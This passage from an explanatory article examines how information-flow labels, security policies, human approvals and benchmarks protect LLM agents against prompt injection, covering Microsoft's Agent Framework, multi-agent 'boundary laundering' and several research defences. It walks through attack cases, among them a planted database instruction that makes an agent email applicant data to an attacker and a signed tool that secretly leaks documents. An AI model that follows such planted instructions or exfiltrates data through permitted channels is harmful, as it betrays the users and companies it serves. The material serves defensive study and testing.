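1. Before a call, the middleware compares the label of the context with what the tool accepts. A developer can set a tool to refuse untrusted contexts, to accept data only up to a certain level of confidentiality, or both.
2. If the call fails the check, the middleware blocks it or asks a person.
3. After a permitted call, the middleware reads the labels on the result and updates the context's label. By default, it puts untrusted content in a variable that the main model can't read directly.

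The November release also fixed problems that rarely show up in a short demonstration. A long-running agent often rebuilds its context from a stored conversation, and some of the messages have no reliable record of their origin. The framework now classifies those messages conservatively, and it stops before running an approved action if the stored history has changed or is incomplete.

The other product is GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. Developers have to turn on its label checks with a feature flag, and neither Microsoft nor GitHub appears to have announced a general release. The agent keeps one label for its context and attaches it to each tool call. Microsoft acknowledges that policies are enforced for only some of the tools on GitHub's own MCP server and that other servers aren't supported. If Alex also connected a chat service, the agent could read a private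 file through a checked tool and send it through an unchecked one.

### Labels from GitHub's server

A developer can label tools written for one agent, but most companies also use tools that other organizations maintain. The Model Context Protocol has no dedicated field for security labels, so Microsoft puts them in the protocol's general metadata field, in both requests and results. Programs that don't understand the labels keep working.

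A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. In Microsoft's example, an agent tries to post in a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, but the text of the post is labeled trusted and readable by only two people. A part with no label of its own takes the label of the part that contains it. This keeps messages short, but a new field in a tool's results can inherit a label that nobody chose for it.

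GitHub has added labels to its MCP server, and companies can turn them on in the server's configuration. The code from May 2026, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), assigns them as follows:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File in a public repository | untrusted | anyone |
| Issue in a public repository | untrusted | anyone |
| File in a private repository | trusted | people with access to the repository |
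| Issue in a private repository | untrusted | people with access to the repository |

Microsoft's description differs from the last row and labels issues in private repositories as trusted. The difference matters if a support employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue. A tool that refuses untrusted contexts would reject an edit based on that email under the label in GitHub's code, but accept it under Microsoft's. GitHub has released newer versions of the code, so a company needs to check the labels in the version it runs.

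Even careful labels are approximations. GitHub's code treats files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them, but a collaborator can save a stranger's text in a file. It treats files in public repositories as untrusted because anyone can propose a change. Reading the company's public code would therefore make Alex's agent untrusted, and a strict policy would then stop it from repairing that code.

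The server sends private data with the marker "private" rather than a list of readers. When the agent is about to send that data somewhere, its software looks up on GitHub who has access, so the list is current. A search across several repositories gets one combined label, so a single private match makes all the results private. A search with no matches counts as public because it returns no repository data. This is slightly too permissive, because the fact that no private file mentions a certain customer can also be sensitive.

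### Three pieces of work for every tool

Many servers supply no labels at all. Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that sits between the agent and such a server and adds them. For each tool, somebody has to provide:

- a *result schema*, which describes the fields in the tool's output;
- a *labelling function*, a short Python program that works out the labels of the result;
- a *policy*, written in a rule language called Rego or chosen from the gateway's built-in ones.

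In the email example from the start, Marco may not see Priya's sales figures yet. The schema for the mail-reading tool has to separate the sender, the recipients and the text, so that the labelling function can use the people on each email as its permitted readers, {Alex, Priya} for one and {Alex, Marco} for the other. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both, because Alex is the only person on both emails. The policy for the sending tool compares the reply's permitted readers with its recipients and stops the agent from sending it to Marco on its own.

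A mistake in the schema, the function or the policy can change the outcome. If the schema treats each email as one block of text, the function can't find the recipients. If Priya wrote to a mailing list, the function has to look up its members. If the reply goes to a group address, the policy has to look up the members too, or it will approve a single harmless-looking address that delivers to fifty people.

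Agent Framework's built-in labels can't express this example. Microsoft documents three confidentiality levels: public, private and *user identity*, which covers personal data and credentials. Both emails would be private. If the sending tool accepts private data, the agent can send the figures to Marco, and if it accepts only public data, the agent can't answer either email. The levels suit a company that mainly wants to keep internal data off public pages. To keep one colleague's information from another, the company needs labels that list who may read the data.

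Companies that can't write three pieces of code for every tool can use a quicker method. MCP servers can attach hints to their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something and whether it reaches an *open world* of outside sources. Microsoft suggests letting read-only tools run freely if they stay within a closed system. A read-only tool that reaches the open world, such as a web search, would run only with public arguments, because the search terms go to an outsider. Destructive tools could always require a person's review.

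The gateway could also infer labels by assuming that everything in a request may affect the result. It would mark results from the open world as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. This is much less work, but the label "private" is too coarse to determine whether Marco may read a particular email. The hints also come from the server, so a malicious server could describe a destructive tool as read-only. A company should use hints only from servers it already trusts.

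### The default for a forgotten label

A company with ten servers of fifteen tools each has 150 tools to label, and it will probably miss some. The framework's default then determines what the agent may do with results from the unlabelled tools. When Microsoft announced the feature in May, an unlabelled tool counted as trusted and public. Microsoft's later documentation lists the default for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public.

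The table compares these defaults with a stricter one that a company could set. It assumes that the model reads each result directly, that the code-editing tool refuses untrusted contexts, and that the comment tool accepts only public data but doesn't check integrity.

| Default for an unlabelled tool | Stranger's web page, then a code edit | Customer records, then a public comment | Harmless public data, then a public comment |
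| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted and public (May) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Untrusted and public (later) | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Untrusted and private (stricter) | refused | refused | refused |

Under the May default, one forgotten label on a web-reading tool would let a stranger's instructions reach the code. The later default, which Microsoft describes as failing closed, prevents this, but it fails closed only for integrity. If Alex's company connects its customer database and forgets to label it, the agent can still post customer records in a public comment, and the broker will treat the comment as harmless.

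A missing confidentiality label is also harder to notice. If the framework wrongly treats a result as untrusted, the agent can't do something it should, and a user complains. But nothing stops working when a private result is treated as public, so the mistake goes unnoticed until somebody finds private data on a public page. The stricter default would block some harmless comments, but each block would lead someone to the missing label. A company with any confidential data should choose the stricter default or refuse to load tools that have no label.

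Microsoft's documentation also contains two rules that are hard to reconcile with the new default. A single piece of content without a label counts as trusted and public, and a tool that declares nothing about its results is supposed to pass on the combined label of its inputs. Under the second rule, a web-reading tool given a trusted address might return a stranger's page as trusted. Developers can't reliably tell from the documentation which rule will apply, so it is worth testing with an unlabelled tool before relying on any of them.

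The framework has a trial mode that tracks labels but blocks nothing. The company can read the log to see which calls it would have blocked, and turn on enforcement once there are few enough false alarms. The log can reveal policies that are too strict, but not missing labels, because it doesn't flag leaks that the checks would have allowed.

Even when labels are correct, one untrusted result in the context restricts the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages, and labels that weaken when the harness shortens a long context. Weakening labels this way would bring back the compaction problem from the agent's memory, where a stranger's claim remains after its label is gone.

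### Who writes the policies

Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel shows how much a policy has to take into account. When an agent wants to post, the policy asks Teams for the channel's members and compares them with the people who may read the text. It then applies these rules in order:

1. If nothing untrusted has influenced the call, allow it.
2. If every member of the channel may already read the text, allow it.
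3. Otherwise, ask a person, and list the members who would gain access.

If the policy can't work out an answer, for example because the member lookup fails, it refuses the call.

The first rule follows a principle called *robust declassification*, which lets data reach new readers only if an attacker couldn't have caused the decision to release it. This protects well against prompt injection but not against honest mistakes. If the agent had read only trusted material, the rule would let it post Priya's figures in a channel that includes Marco. The stricter email rule would have caught the same mistake. Neither rule is wrong, but someone has to decide whether the company is more worried about attackers or about its own agent's carelessness.

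Both rules also depend on who is a member at the time of the check. Someone who joins the channel later may be able to read all earlier posts.

No single person knows enough to write all the labels and policies. The developer of an MCP server knows what each tool returns and changes, but not which employees may see the sales figures. The company's security team knows the company's general rules, but not the details of 150 tools. A user such as Alex may know that Priya is happy for Marco to see the figures today. It would be sensible for the server's developer to supply the schema and labels, the security team to set the policy with help from whoever is responsible for the data, and users to approve individual exceptions.

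Microsoft's design lets a server include a suggested policy when it lists its tools. This would save companies a lot of work, but a malicious server could suggest a policy that allows everything. A company should therefore let a server's policy add restrictions to the company's own policy but never remove any. It also needs to review the labelling function and the policy whenever the server changes a tool, since they may not cover a new field or option.

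Agent Framework's policies are simpler. Most tools need only two settings: whether they accept an untrusted context and how confidential their data may be. A small team could fill these in for dozens of tools in an afternoon, but the settings can't distinguish a corrected typo from a change to a security check. The framework also has a list of tools that may run in an untrusted context, meant for tools such as the issue reader that have to work after the agent has read something untrusted. People will be tempted to add another tool to that list each time a block annoys them.

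### What a person needs to see before approving

By default, the framework blocks a call that breaks a policy. A developer can have it ask the user for approval instead. Microsoft recommends blocking in low-trust production environments, and asking for approval in interactive use, development and testing.

Microsoft lists these approvals among the feature's limitations because they are coarse. The request shows the name of the tool and the label that caused the block. If the agent had read a private file, Alex would be told that it wants to use the comment tool in a private context, whether the comment contained a password or thanked someone for reporting a bug.

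To decide well, Alex needs to see the exact text of the comment and the page where it will appear. He also needs to know who could read it, which private files the agent has read, and whether a stranger's issue came before the request. Microsoft proposes dialogs that highlight some of this, such as where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to what. But its sample Teams policy lists the new readers by internal ID numbers, which few people would recognize.

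The approval must also apply only to what Alex saw. In the November release, Microsoft tied each approval to the stored call that the user had reviewed, so the agent can't swap in a different call afterwards. The release also stopped approvals in one agent from affecting runs where another agent uses it as a tool.

A refusal needs to last too. If Alex says no, the model may retry the call, and a deceived model may keep retrying until he gives in. According to Releasebot, Microsoft changed the .NET sample programs in November to tell the model not to retry a rejected call. This should help if the model hasn't been deceived. In case it has, the broker should remember the refusal and reject the same call without showing Alex another dialog.

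There is little direct evidence about how well people make these decisions. Microsoft states that approvals scale poorly and make people less vigilant, but gives no measurements. Commey's experiment without an approval stage didn't measure how often real reviewers approve carelessly.

Suppose Alex sees 30 requests a day and one in 1,000 is an attack. He would meet an attack about once every 33 working days. If he approved everything without reading it, he would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so he would come to see reading the requests as a waste of effort. Better dialogs can't fully solve this, so the company also has to reduce the number of requests. Labels help because they let the broker allow routine calls without asking anyone.

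Microsoft also wants to show agents the labels and policies so that they can plan around likely blocks. For example, Alex's agent could post its harmless reply before it opens the private file. A deceived model would also see these rules, but that shouldn't weaken a broker whose checks don't depend on secrecy.

### When one agent's answer becomes another's request

All of this becomes harder when agents give work to other agents. Even if each agent handles labels correctly, the agent receiving a request usually treats it as coming from its user. If the request contains text from a stranger, that text becomes trusted without anyone approving it.

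*Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates this with three agents that all use CaMeL. A coordinator can call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asks the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the same data to an outside email address.

1. The database agent fetches the records. Its planning model never reads them, so the planted instruction has no effect.
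2. The coordinator has a quarantined model summarise the records. The coordinator's own planning model doesn't read the summary either.
3. The coordinator's program inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

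The paper calls this *boundary laundering* and argues that it affects almost any group of agents. If users can ask an agent to use any of its tools and pass the result to another tool, an agent that reads untrusted data can put that data into a request to an agent below it. An agent with none below it can return the data to the agent above, which may include it in the next request. A system of two agents is vulnerable if even one tool returns untrusted results.

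The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a *message* and *variables*. The message is the instruction that the receiving agent's planning model reads. The variables hold values that came from tools, and the planning model sees only their names. In the example, the message would ask the notification agent to send Julie the attached summary, and a variable would hold the summary. The interpreter rejects any request whose message depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels as they pass between agents.

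To test the design, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo environment among two to four agents and adds a coordinator. The figures below are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, based on 949 runs for each model and arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
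| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL in each agent already stops nearly all of these attacks. Across all five models, attacks succeeded against it in only about nine runs, all involving boundary laundering. With so few cases, the design argument is better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the difference in the table. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

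On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL in each agent reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. In some others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, which the agent above it used without noticing the substitution.

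The planning models also needed a full description of each tool's output, much like the schemas for Microsoft's gateway. The researchers had to add these descriptions to both benchmarks.

None of these experiments used security policies. They show that the separation keeps planted instructions out of an agent's plan, but not that a company could write good policies for several agents. An attacker can still change the summary that Julie receives, or influence which of two planned steps an agent takes. Multi-CaMeL also has the gap that Garby and colleagues found in how CaMeL labels values after skipped lines, so a value that depends on untrusted data could still end up in a message.

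The design assumes that each agent receives requests from only one other agent and starts afresh for each request. Agents that share a memory, or that send messages back and forth as equals, would need more rules.

Microsoft's MCP labels could also help here, because when one agent uses another as a tool, the request can carry a label. The receiving agent would have to start with that label instead of treating the request as trusted. If the request contained a stranger's text, the agent could still read and summarise, but a strict policy would stop it from editing code or making payments. Multi-CaMeL avoids this restriction by dividing the request so that the instruction stays trusted.

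*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to catch harmful tasks that look innocent once a system has divided them up, such as when one agent reads a password, another rewrites the text and another sends it out. While CaMeL's labels record where data came from, SafeFlow's record kinds of risk, such as access to credentials or sending data outside. A language model assigns many of these labels, and ordinary software carries them from step to step. The software also holds back irreversible actions and checks the path that led to them before any of them run. This can stop a harmful request from the user, which multi-CaMeL would treat as a trusted instruction.

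Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95 to 91 per cent. When attacks tried to hide or divide the evidence, 22.7 per cent succeeded. These rates are far too high for SafeFlow to replace a broker that enforces fixed rules. The causes of its failures include missed labels and missing records of how data passed between two agents.

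Dai and colleagues also varied the policy itself, which few others have done. Increasing the kinds of label from four to fourteen cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 22.1 to 8.9 per cent, but raised the false alarm rate from 5.4 to 7.4 per cent. When they kept the usual seven labels but let only three pass from one agent to another, the attack success rate rose to 22.8 per cent, slightly worse than with four labels that all passed between agents.

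## Testing a framework before and after release

Before Alex's company gives the agent to every employee, it needs to know whether the five premises hold on its own systems and how much ordinary work the broker will block. Published benchmarks help with the second question but hardly at all with the first.

### What an AgentDojo score shows

AgentDojo plants attacks in the data an agent reads, then uses ordinary code to inspect the simulated account after each run. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this code checks, for example, whether the agent sent an email or transferred money, so no language model has to judge the result. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goals as direct requests, to test whether the agent is able to carry them out.

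A good AgentDojo score shows that a defence stops a known set of attacks, and roughly how much it reduces task completion. It doesn't show that a company has secured its sandbox or restricted what its access tokens allow, because the simulation has neither. The attacks are also fairly weak, and *AgentDojo* (2024) describes them as relatively simple. The paper lists 629 attack cases, while the 2026 description lists more than 900, so two published scores may come from different versions.

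Even a score of zero does not prove that a defence stops every attack. If it stops all of n attacks drawn at random, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, or 0.5 per cent for 629 attacks. Real attackers are more dangerous than a random sample because they can choose the attacks that work best.

### Tasks that change along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo also makes defences look more useful than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction it reads later.

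Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require the agent to replan. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves about three applications. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may email the agent a one-time password and ask it to use the password to confirm a payment. An agent that ignores this instruction can't finish the task. The researchers combined the tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. They placed the attacks only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

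The figures below are percentages for agents that use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| PIGuard | uses a second model to filter out suspicious text | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
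| Progent | allows only the tool calls on a list that a model writes and updates | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | enforces limits drawn from an early plan, with a check on departures from it | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | runs a program written before any data arrives | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models tested. Its planning model writes the whole program before the bank asks for a password, so the program has no step for finding one. Progent failed because it had difficulty setting the right permissions for a larger set of tools, and over a long task it eventually blocked almost every tool the agent still needed.

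CaMeL scored zero partly because every task in the benchmark depends on information the agent learns along the way, which is what CaMeL handles worst. Almost none of AgentDojo's tasks do, and neither benchmark is a sample of any company's work. Alex's company should take a few dozen real requests and count how many depend on such information. For an agent that handles issues, the share is probably high, because the issue determines which file to open.

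The researchers also told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, because many had stopped to wait for an answer. That is sensible in an automated test, but agents may complete more tasks than they did here if a company's employees can approve blocked steps.

Task length also matters. Under attack, an undefended GPT-4o completed all two-step tasks but only 23.6 per cent of those that took more than ten steps. A pilot of short requests would therefore lead the company to overestimate how well an agent performs under attack.

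### Defences that are hard to move

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDyn and also got zero. But when they gave the agent the attacker's 28 goals as honest user requests, CaMeL completed 13, so the interpreter was evidently working. Without this check, a tester couldn't distinguish a defence that blocks attacks from one that has lost the ability to act.

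The researchers left CaMeL out of their second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments. It connects each defence to the agent through a single general-purpose interface to a language model. CaMeL's interpreter and tool-specific policies aren't compatible with that interface, and the researchers concluded that adapting CaMeL would have meant replacing the core of the defence. They also left out another defence, ROPE, because using it would have required identifying the sensitive parameters and tracking the origin of data in all 349 environments.

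Spotlighting was easy to move because it only changes how the harness presents text to the model. CaMeL needs descriptions and policies for each tool. Defences like this, which enforce rules on particular tools, are the hardest to compare, and a table that includes only defences that were easy to connect will tend to omit them. A company that adopts CaMeL's design for its own tools should treat the result as a new system and test it from the beginning.

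Connecting a defence to a new model can also go wrong. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, Wang and colleagues recorded 510 successful attacks out of 560 against an agent using Progent, compared with 180 against an agent with no defence. Progent filters tool calls, which shouldn't make an agent nearly three times as easy to attack. The cause could be a weakness in Progent or a fault in the adapter or the scoring, so a tester who gets such a result should read the individual runs before drawing any conclusion.

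### Attackers who know the defence

Most benchmarks use attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew how each one worked and could keep trying. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero. Spotlighting let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

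All twelve depended on a model to resist or recognise malicious text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested whether a check outside the model would hold up better in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They studied Progent, which uses fixed rules to decide each tool call but relies on a language model to generate the list of permitted calls. Their attacker knew this and tried to get the model to add a harmful action to the list, using planted text that described the action as a routine step someone had already authorised.

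The test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three of AgentDojo's four environments, with eight user tasks in each and three repetitions.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one. The researchers suggest that its milder wording persuaded the agent less, and that this outweighed any gain against the model that writes the permissions. The result may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They tried only one attack template and didn't use automated optimisation or restrict the attacker to tools that Progent had already permitted. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds security tools of this kind. Progent needed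 about 15 times as many model calls per task.

In the workspace environment, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers read the logs and found that the planted instruction had reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question. That environment therefore provides no evidence about Progent, but it still lowers the averages in every column.

Wang and colleagues built a more persistent attacker, a program that starts from cases an agent has handled safely, rewrites the planted text and keeps a new version only if the attack succeeds and the agent still finishes the user's task. This produced 82 attacks that a user might never notice. The team's best harness, also developed by automated search, let through 5 of AgentDyn's 560 fixed attacks with Qwen3.5, or 0.9 per cent. It let through 15 of the 82 adapted attacks, or 18 per cent, even though the search that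 produced it had used those attacks as feedback, so attacks not used in the search might succeed more often.

### Conflux's search without a language model

Better attacks still test one model's response to particular wording. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, remove the language model from the test altogether. Their system records every person whose information influenced an action, and it allows the action only if each of them could have carried it out directly. If D is that set of people and P(u) is what person u may do, the permitted actions are

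⋂ P(u), for all u in D

Under this rule, a stranger's issue can never lead to a code edit, because the stranger has no right to edit the code. The rule uses the company's existing permissions, so nobody has to write a separate policy for each tool.

The attacker may control everything that some of these people write, and may persuade the model to propose anything. The attacker can't change the company's permissions, the checking software or the record of who wrote what. The proof needs five assumptions:

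- every action goes through the check;
- the record includes everyone who influenced the action;
- the software applies the rule as written;
- the action it carries out is the one it checked, under the current permissions;
- the set D is known and not empty.

A program called SLED checks a small formal description of the defence, with a few people, documents, permissions and tools. It replaces the language model with an opponent that can propose any well-formed action at any step. SLED then tries every possible sequence of actions up to a set length and reports any that breaks the rule. This covers attacks that nobody has thought to write, but it tests only the description, so the real software could still contain a bug that the description leaves out.

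A second program, SLED-V, checks for a subtler mistake, in which a test passes because the description makes a violation impossible whatever the rules are. SLED-V weakens the rules one at a time. If no weakening produces a violation, the original pass is no evidence that the rules enforce anything. The reference example for this check has only one person, one action and one yes-or-no permission, so it is much simpler than a company's system.

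Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also describe a case where their proof doesn't hold. An attacker controls a gateway that delivers messages to the agent, and uses it to forward an honest message from a trusted employee but hold back another that contradicts it. The record correctly names the employee as the author but doesn't mention the gateway, even though the gateway determined what the agent will do. The second assumption fails, and the check approves an action the attacker caused. At Alex's company, a compromised mail filter or search index could have the same effect without adding any text of its own.

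In the paper's AgentDojo runs, the agent only read data. The paper points out that such runs can't show whether the defence stops harmful actions, because the agent never attempted any.

### Switching the protection off

A test of the enforcement should show that an attack works without the protection and fails with it. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to malicious tools. They built a tool that reads text from images and has its publisher's valid signature. It does its job, but a hidden routine keeps documents from earlier calls and adds them to the next request the tool is allowed to send. The researchers placed *canaries*, unique made-up values, in the private documents. If a canary reached a server that shouldn't have it, the tool had leaked private data.

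Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which controls the files and servers that a tool may use, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server. It didn't stop the hidden routine in any trial, because the routine used a permitted server. The researchers' own defence runs each call in fresh copies of the tool, and each copy receives only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this defence, while the alternatives leaked in 5.9 to 74.5 per cent of runs.

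Their results table distinguishes zeros where the defence prevented a leak from zeros where the malicious code sent nothing even without the defence, so the defence wasn't tested. One of their attacks leaked every time when packaged for MCPGuard but was inactive in their own version of the tool, so they don't count its zero there as a success. By the same standard, Narisetty and colleagues' workspace runs and Conflux's read-only runs don't test enforcement.

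Alex's company could test each of the five premises in this way, on a copy of its system with fake secrets and test accounts. Scripts should make the requests, as in Commey's suite of 74 attacks, so that the result doesn't depend on whether a model is tricked into making them.

| Premise | Test | Protection off | Protection on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete mediation | A script in the agent's sandbox sends a canary to a test server without using a tool. | With the network rules removed, the canary arrives. | Nothing arrives. |
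| Properly delegated authority | The invoice agent tries to pay a test invoice with the token from Dana's question. | With Dana's full scope in the token, the payment goes through. | The accounting service refuses. |
| Labels that persist | The harness stores a summary of a false issue, compacts the context and restarts. A script then retrieves the summary and requests a code edit. | With labels left out of the store, the edit goes through. | The broker refuses. |
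| Uncompromised broker | A program in the agent's account tries to read a fake key from the broker's process and change a rule. | With the broker in the same account, both attempts succeed. | Both fail. |
| Correct labels and policies | A script reads a fake customer record through each tool and asks to post it publicly. | With the policy disabled, the comment appears. | The broker refuses for every tool. |

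Each test also needs a harmless counterpart, such as an ordinary comment that should go through. Otherwise a crashed broker would pass every test by blocking everything.

The last row is the weakest, because it covers only the data that the testers thought of. They can improve it by borrowing SLED-V's method and deleting the policy's rules one by one. If they delete the rule that protects the sales figures and every test still passes, they have no test for that rule.

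The company also has to test the settings it will use in production. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about this problem. It proves guarantees for a strict version of its broker, but all its experiments use a more permissive one that can restore some blocked calls and send repaired calls without a final check. The good benchmark results therefore come from a version that the proof doesn't fully cover. A company makes the same mistake if it tests with every rule on and then adds exceptions the week before launch.

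### Better models and small failure rates

All this work would be unnecessary if models ignored every planted instruction, and they have become much better at ignoring them. Without any defence, 0.9 per cent of AgentDyn's standard attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did 3.0 per cent of a hand-adapted set. The model still completed about 70 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent tests of CaMeL. A company could reasonably question the use of a broker that blocks a large share of its work to prevent attacks that so rarely succeed.

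But an attacker can try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an automated attacker adapted its attempts.

| Attempts | Attacker succeeds at least once | Expected if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The last column comes from 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because the model resists almost everything in some situations and gives way quickly in others. An attacker who can open a hundred public issues would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Newer models may do better than Opus 4.5, but AgentDyn warns that the attacks in its benchmark are weak against the latest models, so low scores on it give an optimistic picture of security.

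To keep the chance of even one successful attack below 1 per cent over 10,000 independent attempts, a model would have to fail less than about once in a million attempts. By the 3/n rule, showing this through tests alone would take about three million attempts without a failure. Repeating an attack doesn't make a fixed rule in a broker more likely to fail, but the rule can contain a bug, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

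Better reasoning also can't make up for missing information about who wrote a text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt imagine two runs in which the model reads exactly the same text, written by an authorised employee in one and by an attacker in the other. A model that sees only the text has to treat both runs alike, so it will either obey the attacker or refuse the employee. Software outside the model has to supply the writer's identity. They also show that if the company's permissions allow two actions and only one does what the user wants, the permissions can't identify which. Better models therefore remain useful even with a perfect broker.

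The cost of lost tasks should still be compared with the harm the broker prevents. In an invented example, an agent handles 2,000 tasks a month, each worth $4, and the broker blocks 15 per cent of them, so the company loses $1,200 a month. If 20 attacks a month reach the agent and the model follows 3 per cent of them, the broker prevents 0.6 successful attacks a month, assuming it stops them all. The broker pays for itself if the average successful attack would cost more than $2,000.

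A fraudulent payment or a leaked customer database could easily cost more than that, while a foolish public comment would usually cost far less. The company could therefore enforce strict rules for payments and private data and rely mainly on the model for harmless public replies. A public reply is harmless only if the agent hasn't read anything private first.

### Testing after release

The tests above show only how a system behaves at the time of testing. After release, its tools, policies and models will all change, often at different times and sometimes without the company's involvement.

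**Updated tools.** A new version can pass every functional test and carry a valid signature while containing code that runs only when a document includes a particular phrase. Aun and colleagues include such a tool in their attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues show that a review before installation may be unable, even in principle, to determine whether a tool is safe. In their example, two email tools have identical code, but one comes with written instructions for the model to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who looks only at the code will reach the same verdict on both. The company should hold back each new version until it has reviewed the labels and policies again and rerun the canary tests. Because these tests can miss dormant code, the company must keep the limits on what the tool can receive and send, whatever the result.

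Before changing a policy, the company can run the new version over a few weeks of recorded requests and list every decision that would change. Somebody should read all the refusals that would become approvals, since these are where a mistake could cause harm. The records can't show how the agent would have continued if the new policy had refused a call partway through a task.

The enforcement tests don't use a model, so their results should stay the same when the company switches to a new one. If the results change, something besides the model has changed too. The number of completed tasks, approval requests and retries after a refusal may shift, and the company can measure by how much only by running a new trial with real requests. A defence that itself uses a model, as Progent does to write its permissions, needs a full new round of attacks.

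After an incident, rerunning the agent may not reproduce what happened, because a model can respond differently to the same context. Investigators therefore need a record that lets them repeat the broker's decision. PACE stores an exact copy of each proposed call before checking it, along with the origin of each argument. It records blocked, cancelled and uncertain calls as well as successful ones, and it never rewrites an entry. A version number changes whenever anyone alters a policy, a tool description, a permission or the code that connects a tool, so investigators can tell which rules applied at the time and recheck the decision without rerunning the agent.

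Suppose the record shows that the broker allowed a public comment containing customer data because a new database field had no label. The company can put a fake value in that field, confirm that the old settings leak it, add the label and confirm that the leak has stopped. It should run this test before every later release, because the next update to the database tool could remove the label.
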